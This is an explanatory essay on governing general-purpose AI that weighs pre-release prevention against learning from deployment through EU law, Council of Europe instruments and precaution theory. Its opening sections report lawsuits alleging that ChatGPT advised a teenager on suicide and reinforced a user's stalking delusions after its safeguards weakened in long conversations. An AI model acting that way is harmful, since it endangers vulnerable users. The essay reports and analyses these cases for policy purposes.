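# Preventing Harm Beforehand or Learning from Deployment in the Governance of General-Purpose AI

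## What do prior prevention and learning by deployment mean?

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products, so its maker cannot list its uses in advance. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Two broad, competing approaches aim to protect people from the harm such models can do. Prior prevention requires those responsible for a system to identify and prevent harms before anyone releases or uses it. Learning by deployment means releasing the system, usually in steps, observing how people use it and correcting what goes wrong. The two approaches start from different beliefs about how much anyone can know before release, but many actual rules combine them.

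The two approaches differ on the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents then found months of conversations with ChatGPT in which, Gizmodo reported, the chatbot allegedly advised him on suicide. In August they sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue in their complaint that the company was able to detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

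On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that it had "learned over time" that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules.

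Someone who favours prior prevention will say that a company offering a conversational product to the general public, including teenagers, should have tested very long conversations first. A defender of learning by deployment will answer that no laboratory reproduces months of one person's life, and that OpenAI found the weakness because people used the product. The company's later work partly supports both sides. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training that helps the model read a late request in light of earlier signs of distress, and short notes that carry such signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI did learn, but this improvement came thirteen months after Raine's death. The tests also used simulated conversations, which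 makes it harder to maintain that only real users could have exposed the problem.

Many such disputes are now before the courts. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) counted more than two dozen suits against chatbot makers by May 2026. In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The company is also accused of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

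### When a rule acts, and what justifies it

Whether a rule acts before or after release is a separate question from whether it is justified by people's rights or by a balance of costs and benefits. People often confuse the two questions, but many rules do not fit the pattern in which rules acting before release rest on rights and rules acting afterwards rest on costs and benefits.

Western governments long preferred to let digital technology arrive before regulating it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that since the 1990s, internet companies have generally faced liability only once someone has broken the law, not for failing to anticipate a harm. Legislators reserved advance restrictions for exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning. The European Union's AI Act departed from this approach by applying the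 methods of product safety law to AI before it reaches the market.

A cost-benefit analysis justifies a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and picking the highest total. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an argument from rights that the philosopher Simon Caney made about climate change. Caney argues that human rights are too fundamental to discount, so if one course of action might plausibly violate them and another would not, we must take the other, however unlikely the violation. Appeals to rights and early action often go together because the argument from rights requires only a plausible threat. A cost-benefit analysis requires probabilities, which for a new technology tend to come from use.

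Still, in practice, the justification for a rule does not determine when it applies. When the European Commission was preparing its AI law, the digital rights organisation Access Now called for independent human rights impact assessments both before use and at regular intervals afterwards. The resulting AI Act lets authorities recall a system already on the market because it endangers fundamental rights. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for not weighing risks against benefits, which is an objection to the justification for its duties rather than their timing. Cost-benefit reasoning can even support holding back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision may be irreversible and better information may arrive later, the reversible option should be given extra value because it keeps other choices open.

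Scholars disagree about how to classify the AI Act. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* contrasts it with the EU's data protection regulation, which it describes as rights-based, and argues that the move to a risk-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that although the Act's stated aim is to protect fundamental rights, it lets providers manage risk within their own quality systems and accept, within bounds, residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the required safeguards are in place. Environmental impact assessment, by comparison, requires a public decision before a project goes ahead. A law can therefore invoke rights and act before release while still tolerating some harm.

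### Weak and strong precaution

Much of the case for prior prevention comes from environmental law, particularly the precautionary principle. The standard statement of the principle's weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

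The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Its usual source is a statement from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed that the proponent of a threatening activity should carry that burden rather than the public. They also said that decision-makers must examine the alternatives, including no action.

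According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shift means that the proponent has to reach a set threshold of evidence before proceeding, where otherwise opponents would have to reach one before the state could intervene. Critics sometimes think a company must prove absolute safety, which the encyclopedia calls a misconception. The shift also changes who gathers information, because it gives companies a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if they can sell until someone proves harm. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, lists the clear message to firms that they must do this research as one of the principle's benefits.

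In the Raine case, weak precaution would have let a regulator demand safeguards for long conversations before anyone had proved that chatbots contribute to suicide. Strong precaution could have kept ChatGPT from teenagers, or from everyone, until OpenAI had shown that its safeguards worked.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle because it gives no direction. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. On this view, withholding a chatbot is also risky if some people in distress would have found help through it. Sunstein thought the principle seems workable only because people consider some risks and overlook others. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they notice the dangers that come easily to mind.

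Defenders reply that hardly anyone proposes such a sweeping rule. Most versions apply only to grave threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that they had often led to no regulation, or only to mild measures that were easy to undo, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. Strong precaution is therefore defensible for grave threats, but someone still has to decide which AI harms are grave enough.

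Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, argues that we should choose the option with the least bad worst case when four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the likelihoods, we care little about gains beyond a guaranteed minimum, the other options could end unacceptably, and the threat is realistic. Everyday chatbots fit these conditions poorly because people do care about what they gain from them. Catastrophic risk fits better, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to it. The paper argues that an unsettled scientific debate about whether AI threatens humanity could in theory call for precautionary regulation under international law.

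### The Collingridge dilemma

Precaution is a rule for acting without knowledge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, explained why that knowledge tends to come late. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is rarely the case. In the early stages, they can change it but know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge 1980, p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

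*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today these harms are well known but hard to remove, because the car has become what Collingridge called entrenched. Other technologies have grown up around it, so changing the car means changing them as well.

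Collingridge considered early prediction hopeless, so he concentrated on making later control easier. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could easily undo. Learning by deployment is similar in spirit, but it follows this advice only if developers find their mistakes quickly and the early mistakes are minor. According to the Raines, neither was true.

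Croy raised a deeper objection, that correction costs money and people who are truly ignorant of a harm cannot tell how much to spend or where to spend it. If people in 1908 could not anticipate air pollution, they could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Some prediction therefore has to come first, and Croy concluded that predictive knowledge is usually a matter of degree, somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The objection seems right, and it applies to chatbots. A developer who does not suspect that safeguards weaken in long conversations has no particular reason to monitor the long ones.

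Regulators face this dilemma too. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They argue that governments can revise their rules and so need not choose between acting on the wrong problem and waiting too long, though they admit that institutions tend to prefer stability. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that waiting for fuller information can make action less worthwhile. For example, closing borders against a pandemic does the most good at the start, when officials know least.

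### How general-purpose models sharpen the dilemma

Prediction and control are both harder with a general-purpose AI model. Prediction is harder because there is no single use to predict from and because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, developers can forecast the average improvement from a larger training run much better than they can forecast which particular abilities it will bring. Control is harder because so many products depend on the same model that a small defect can spread to all of them. It helps that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which no carmaker in 1908 could do, but the change also reaches every product built on the model.

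*Accountability of Generative AI* (2025) argues that assessing one application at a time captures only one aspect of generative AI and misses its general risk. EU legislators ran into this problem while writing the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring by public authorities, placed detailed duties on high-risk uses in fields like employment and law enforcement, required transparency for a limited-risk group, and left the rest to voluntary codes. But a single language model can both screen job applicants, which the proposal classed as high-risk, and filter spam, which it did not.

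People noticed the gap before ChatGPT existed. Uuk (2026), who worked on the provisions for the Future of Life Institute, recounts the history in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The institute, an advocacy organisation, warned of the problem in August 2021. That November the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, and the French presidency developed the idea during 2022. By the end of that year the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should carry some duties. Kretschmer and colleagues describe a broad exemption in the agreed text for providers that, in good faith, excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions.

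ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the question urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

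Uuk sees this as evidence that the legislature adapted, and the text did change a great deal. But the same dates illustrate what Collingridge meant by slow control, since ChatGPT had been in public use for more than three and a half years before the Commission could fine anyone under these provisions. The Act defines systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, a definition that Kolt and colleagues think largely ignores how unpredictably failures spread through connected systems.

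### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms escape the tests before release because they depend on scale, time, users or surroundings. They fall into five kinds.

- Rare failures: a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not turn up in a test of ten thousand, yet it will occur hundreds of times in hundreds of millions.
- Misuse by adapting users: people keep trying ways around a safeguard and pass on the ones that work.
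- Effects that build up in one person over time: emotional dependence or a delusion can grow over weeks of conversation in which no single message looks alarming.
- Effects of how others integrate the model: a defect that hardly matters in a chatbot may do serious damage inside a trading tool or a water treatment plant.
- Effects on society that need wide adoption: when new models train on text that earlier models produced, errors and biases can compound from one generation to the next.

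Some of these harms could not have shown up in any test, while others were missed because nobody tested for them. This difference matters in court. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, a suit over a stalker whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly fed will probably depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether it was reasonably predictable that a chatbot could reinforce delusional thinking in a vulnerable user. The answer can change from one year to the next. A review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026 found that chatbots may validate or amplify delusional beliefs, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis. A developer that releases a model after that date will find it much harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

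## What do rights-based instruments require before an AI system is released?

People can prevent only the harms they foresee, so a law that requires prevention must specify how thoroughly they have to look for risks and what follows if a danger remains. Several European instruments do both by reference to human or fundamental rights. Among them, a treaty binds states, the AI Act binds companies and the organisations that use their systems, and data protection law binds whoever decides what to do with personal data.

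### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on the subject (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 16, each state that joins must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect how severe and how probable the possible effects are, and they must continue throughout a system's life. Testing before first use is the last requirement listed and applies only "where appropriate", so a state could comply without making every developer test every chatbot.

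The drafters did not expect to foresee everything. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation of it, describes assessment at the start as "only a first, albeit critical, step". It also says that AI will bring challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting".

Article 16 also requires a state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" where it considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state must consider a ban but may choose another measure, and each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks, suggests that states first look for ways to mitigate the risk, and recommends review procedures so that they can lift a ban once the risk has fallen.

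States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting for them, but for other firms they may either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

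The convention is not yet in force, although some web pages say it is. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them by member states. It will take effect about three months after those requirements are met. Switzerland may be among the next to ratify. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), a conference in Zurich in September was to discuss the country's path to ratification.

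The EU declared at ratification that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. The Act's contents and timetable therefore matter more than the convention's for a company selling chatbots in Europe.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe has also published a method for the kind of assessment that Article 16 calls for, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The guidance is voluntary, and public bodies and companies may use all or part of it.

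Under HUDERIA, an assessment team first describes the system, its purpose and the people it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in the field where the system will operate. It estimates the severity and probability of each possible harm. Severity covers scale (how serious the harm would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people could return to their earlier situation). HUDERIA contains no formula for combining these estimates, but it advises teams to consider grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, which helps keep the worst cases from being lost in an average.

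The team then makes an early decision about whether to go ahead at all. A set of "zero questions" helps it judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, including whether existing technology or procedures could solve the problem better and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to manage the risks. If the team concludes that the use is incompatible with human rights, the process ends and nobody builds or deploys the system.

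Under HUDERIA, where the risks are significant, the team may consult the people affected, examine the harms in more detail and write a mitigation plan. The plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected to their earlier position and, as a last resort, compensate them. The last two steps are needed only if prevention fails. Although HUDERIA is designed to prevent harm beforehand, it also treats phased release to a limited group, one of the main tools for learning from deployment, as a way of reducing risk.

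### The AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 5 is the closest the Act comes to pure prevention. It bans a short list of practices, including manipulating people through subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, and building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Most of these bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Two more, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

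An impact assessment cannot make a banned practice lawful, but some bans depend on questions of degree. Manipulation, for example, falls under Article 5 only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Lawyers can therefore still argue about proportionality when determining whether a ban applies.

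Article 9 governs high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment or deciding who receives public benefits. The provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is a departure from the intended purpose that a sensible person would expect, such as a busy doctor relying too heavily on a diagnostic tool.

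The provider must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. It must also test the system before putting it on the market. The provider may sell the system only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act sets no threshold for "acceptable", and for most of the listed uses the provider makes the judgement without an outside assessor. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information. That probably leaves out some of the harms that depend on wide adoption, since no single provider could prevent them through design. Article 9 also applies to a system with an intended purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model has separate duties, and Article 9 applies only when someone turns the model into a high-risk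 system.

Article 27, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* page, requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services when they deploy most kinds of listed high-risk system. It also covers organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set the price of life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what could harm them and how staff will oversee it. It must also explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

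The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority but does not need permission to proceed. If a risk remains, Article 27 requires a plan for dealing with it but does not separately require the deployer to abandon the project.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment as 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law will follow on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Meanwhile, the EU has bound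 itself to a treaty that it promised to carry out largely through rules that do not yet apply.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Under Article 35, an organisation must assess the risks to people before it processes their personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for them. The assessment describes the processing and its purpose, examines whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The organisation must carry out a review when the risk changes.

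Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an organisation that still expects a high risk despite its safeguards must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such outside check before use.

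The check has two limits, however. The organisation initially decides whether its remaining risk is high, so an optimistic assessment may never reach the authority. The GDPR also concerns personal data, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without processing any would mostly fall outside it, although people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. The two impact assessments are meant to fit together, and a deployer can reuse relevant parts of its GDPR assessment as a basis for the one required by Article 27 of the AI Act.

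### The duty to act on known dangers

The European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, dates from 1950 and does not mention AI, but the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must sometimes protect people from dangers that others create. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The Court held that authorities breach the right to life if they knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The family lost their right-to-life claim because they could not show that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

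The Court has applied similar reasoning to dangerous activities that threaten the public at large. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people, almost two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The Court held that the authorities should have acted.

This duty begins when the state knows of a danger. It may have to act before a product is released if the danger is already clear, or years later if evidence emerges in use. A government that ignored repeated findings that chatbots reinforce delusions in vulnerable people would find its inaction harder to defend each year, but it is uncertain how far the Court would extend its case law to AI.

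*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* takes the argument much further. It bases its case for precaution against human extinction partly on the right to life, which it interprets as obliging states to regulate AI. It also criticises the Framework Convention for failing to address this danger. The paper's conclusion may be right as policy, but the case law offers only limited support, because the officials in Istanbul had a specific warning about a particular rubbish tip.

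### An employment service and its chatbot

Suppose a public employment service wants to put a general chatbot on its website to answer questions about vacancies, training and benefits. It plans to buy access to a commercial model and add its own instructions. An assessment team works through HUDERIA and notes where the AI Act and the GDPR require similar information.

The team can make useful progress before launch. It compares the chatbot with a better search page and with hiring more advisers. It identifies groups who could fare worse, such as people with little digital experience or a weak command of the national language. HUDERIA notes that historic hiring data can carry discrimination into a new system, so the team tests whether the chatbot suggests different careers to otherwise identical men and women. The team also plans to tell users that they are talking to a machine, a duty that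 the Council of Europe's explanatory report says is likely to apply to chatbots on government websites.

If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a benefit claim, a person could lose several weeks' income. The scale of this harm is serious for someone without savings, and its scope could be large because thousands of people may ask the same question. The service could reverse some of the harm by accepting late claims from people the chatbot misled, but it could not undo an eviction. The team could avoid much of this harm by having the chatbot show the official page instead of its own answer. To correct any remaining mistakes, it could keep a record of the conversations and reopen the affected claims.

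Other parts of the assessment are harder to complete, and the table marks those that require the team to describe uses nobody can yet list.

| Subject of the question | What the team can write before launch | What nobody can list yet |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Information about vacancies, training and benefits | The other things people will bring to it, from debts to depression |
| People affected | Registered jobseekers and the service's staff | Relatives, employers and others whose details users type in |
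| Probability of harm | Error rates on a set of test questions | Error rates in long conversations unlike the test questions |
| Repurposing | Advisers may use it to summarise case files | Uses that later models or connected tools will make possible |
| Misuse and out-of-scope use | Attempts to extract personal data or produce false references | Methods that users have not yet invented |

The team can write something in every box, and a good team will think of more uses than a careless one, but the last column will never be empty. Probability is the hardest to assess, because estimating it requires some idea of how often people will use the chatbot in each way. HUDERIA does list large language models among the techniques that are hard to predict. It recommends carefully supervised pilots where experience is lacking, and calls for a new assessment when someone repurposes a system.

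Duties under the AI Act also depend on a system's purpose, which can change after release. A chatbot that only explains how to apply for a benefit is probably not high-risk, so Article 27 would not require an assessment even after December 2027. But if advisers start pasting in applications and asking which candidates to put forward for a job, they are using the chatbot to select candidates, which is a high-risk use. If the service adopts this practice, it may also take on the provider's duties under Article 9, because it has changed the purpose of a general system. The law would then require work before deployment on a use that emerged only after deployment. Managers could forbid the practice in advance only if they had thought of it.

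The GDPR's requirements depend less on how the chatbot is classified. The service would almost certainly process personal data on a large scale, including some health data, so it should carry out an Article 35 assessment before launch whether or not the chatbot ranks anyone.

### Must all harm be ruled out?

The operative duties in the Framework Convention do not forbid every system that might violate a right, although a reader could take Article 1's aim of activities "fully consistent with human rights" that way. States must grade their measures by the severity and probability of harm and ensure that harmful effects are "adequately addressed". According to the explanatory report, they may also decide how to balance competing interests and may take expected benefits to society into account.

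The other instruments also accept some risk. Article 9 permits acceptable residual risk, the GDPR permits risks below its threshold, and the Court in Strasbourg expects reasonable measures. HUDERIA allows a system to proceed when its benefits outweigh its risks. Only the bans rule out a use altogether, and they cover few uses of general-purpose AI. For everything else, the law requires people to look for harm in advance and reduce it in proportion to its gravity, which is a form of prior prevention but does not amount to the strong precautionary principle.

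### Why rights-based law acts early

One argument for acting early is that people often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them. A rejected jobseeker, for example, does not see the ranking behind the decision. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, people who do not know about an effect on their rights, or lack information about it, cannot use the available remedies. Complaints and lawsuits will therefore miss many harms. This is a strong argument against relying on complaints but a weaker one against learning from deployment in general, because an independent auditor with access to the records might detect a pattern that no applicant could see. The auditor might also find that pattern before release if suitable test data exist.

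Compensation is another weak point because money can replace a missed benefit payment but cannot restore a life or make private information secret again. HUDERIA places compensation last for this reason. The strength of this argument depends on the harm. If a chatbot recommends an unsuitable training course, correction afterwards may be good enough.

The burden also falls unevenly. HUDERIA gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to errors in a model that allocates public benefits. They often have less money and time to recover from a mistake and little say in how a public body designs its systems, while the public body saves money and its supplier profits. The people most at risk therefore have a claim to be heard before launch, when managers can still change or drop the project.

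### Does risk-based law bargain with rights?

Campaigners accept these arguments and complain that the AI Act does not fully apply them. In 2021 Access Now urged the EU to regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. It held that rights are not negotiable, so a company should have to show that its system respects them however low it rates the risk. The campaigners fear that if the law allows for acceptable risk, a person's right not to suffer discrimination becomes one factor to weigh among others. In a related criticism, *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that risk-based law concentrates on measurable dangers and so neglects what generative AI may do to public debate and to trust in the institutions that support it.

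Pavlidis (2026) is more favourable, noting that the AI Act makes fundamental rights part of its legal obligations throughout a system's life. A deeper reply is that rights law itself involves weighing rights against other interests. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with privacy or free expression if the law authorises it and it is necessary in a democratic society. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits proportionate limits that respect the essence of a right. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, but most rights that a chatbot is likely to affect are not.

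The reply refutes the claim that any balancing betrays rights, but it does not settle who should do the balancing. In a human rights case, the state must justify the interference to an independent court, and the person affected can respond. Under Article 9, a company usually decides whether the risk from its own product is acceptable, and the people who will bear that risk may never see the reasoning. The campaigners' complaint is persuasive here, but independent review, publication of the assessment and a right to challenge it would address much of the complaint without requiring zero risk.

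General-purpose AI adds a difficulty that better procedure cannot remove, because assessors have to weigh possible interferences with rights before anyone knows what many of them will be. A judge weighing a surveillance law, by contrast, can read what it allows the police to do.

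## What is the argument for learning from deployment?

Even a careful assessment before release misses some uses of a general-purpose AI model. Defenders of learning from deployment conclude that a longer search soon stops being worthwhile, because the missing knowledge comes from seeing how people use the model.

Supporters of learning from deployment argue that no set of tests fully covers real use, so each release teaches the developer something that helps make the next system safer. They also argue that schools, courts, employers and regulators need time to adapt, and cope better with several modest changes than with one large one. They add that delay withholds benefits from people the system would have helped.

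The steps in this argument support different kinds of release. A developer can find many faults by giving a model only to its own staff or a small group of users. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused access to a new model after limited internal use revealed failures its evaluations had missed, and had restored access after revising the model and its safeguards. This is good evidence that tests are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the public had to be involved. The case for public release rests more on society's need to adapt and on the losses caused by delay, both of which are harder to measure than faults.

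### Wildavsky and "trial without error"

The argument predates general-purpose AI. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) argued that people who must know every outcome in advance can do nothing new, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers make the second generation safer by learning from the first, which they cannot do if the first is never built. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the developer has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

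Wildavsky developed this into a theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with his son Adam, explains what each strategy requires. To anticipate well, people need to know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience requires less foresight but more resources of general use, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can apply to problems they did not expect.

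*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, quotes the book's standard for decisions: "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice." Wildavsky thought that the same objects carry both safety and danger, so banning a product removes both. He also held that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks, because otherwise it loses the ability to adapt. His model was a market in which many people make small, separate trials, some of which fail.

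Wildavsky supported prevention in some cases. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people can predict a change and know what to do about it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that we would need to anticipate the difficulties from which we could not recover if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relies on varied sources can respond when one fails.

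That last remark makes Wildavsky's argument harder to apply to AI, because a fault in a model that many products share is hardly a small, separate trial. Short points out that backups divide risk only if they fail independently, and two products built on the same model may well fail together.

Short also disputes Wildavsky's evidence. Wildavsky reasoned that since society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the things that bring those hazards must do more good than harm. Short replies that scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards through study and careful monitoring, much of it organised by governments. If so, the historical record supports trial and error combined with monitoring, which is a narrower claim than Wildavsky's.

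### Permissionless innovation

Wildavsky's book inspired *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst at the R Street Institute. The title refers to the idea that innovators should not need approval before they create something. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls this idea "just about freedom" and contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. He thus adds a claim about liberty to Wildavsky's case, which was chiefly about what makes people safer. The claim about liberty would hold even if some experiments turned out badly.

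In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer accepts that many hybrid approaches exist but argues that the crucial choice is which default the law starts from. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws to deal with specific abuses.

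These ideas now appear regularly in American disputes over AI bills. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited *Searching for Safety* against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed (AEI 2024). The institute objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. The libertarian magazine Reason used the argument against a Hawaii bill to create an office that would decide when companies could offer new AI tools to consumers. The magazine repeated the misconception, mentioned earlier, that the precautionary principle requires proof of absolute safety. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites Thierer for the more moderate complaint that the instinct to legislate is often stronger than the justification for it.

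Thierer's exception is narrower than it looks, because a threat usually becomes concrete only after somebody has gathered evidence of it. Permissionless innovation also doesn't require companies to study what happens after release, so a company can release a product and learn nothing from it. Anyone who justifies releasing a product by what people will learn from it has to accept a duty to monitor the results and correct problems.

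### OpenAI and continuous progress

OpenAI accepts that duty in principle and calls it "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposes deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise situations in which there is only "one shot to get it right". It argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low.

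Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made explicit the assumption that AI progress is continuous. The company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, the only way to prepare would be to practise by treating today's systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI now explains its decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as caution of this kind. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

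In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restates the position. He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. He writes that society must contend with each level of capability in turn. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious problems together before going further.

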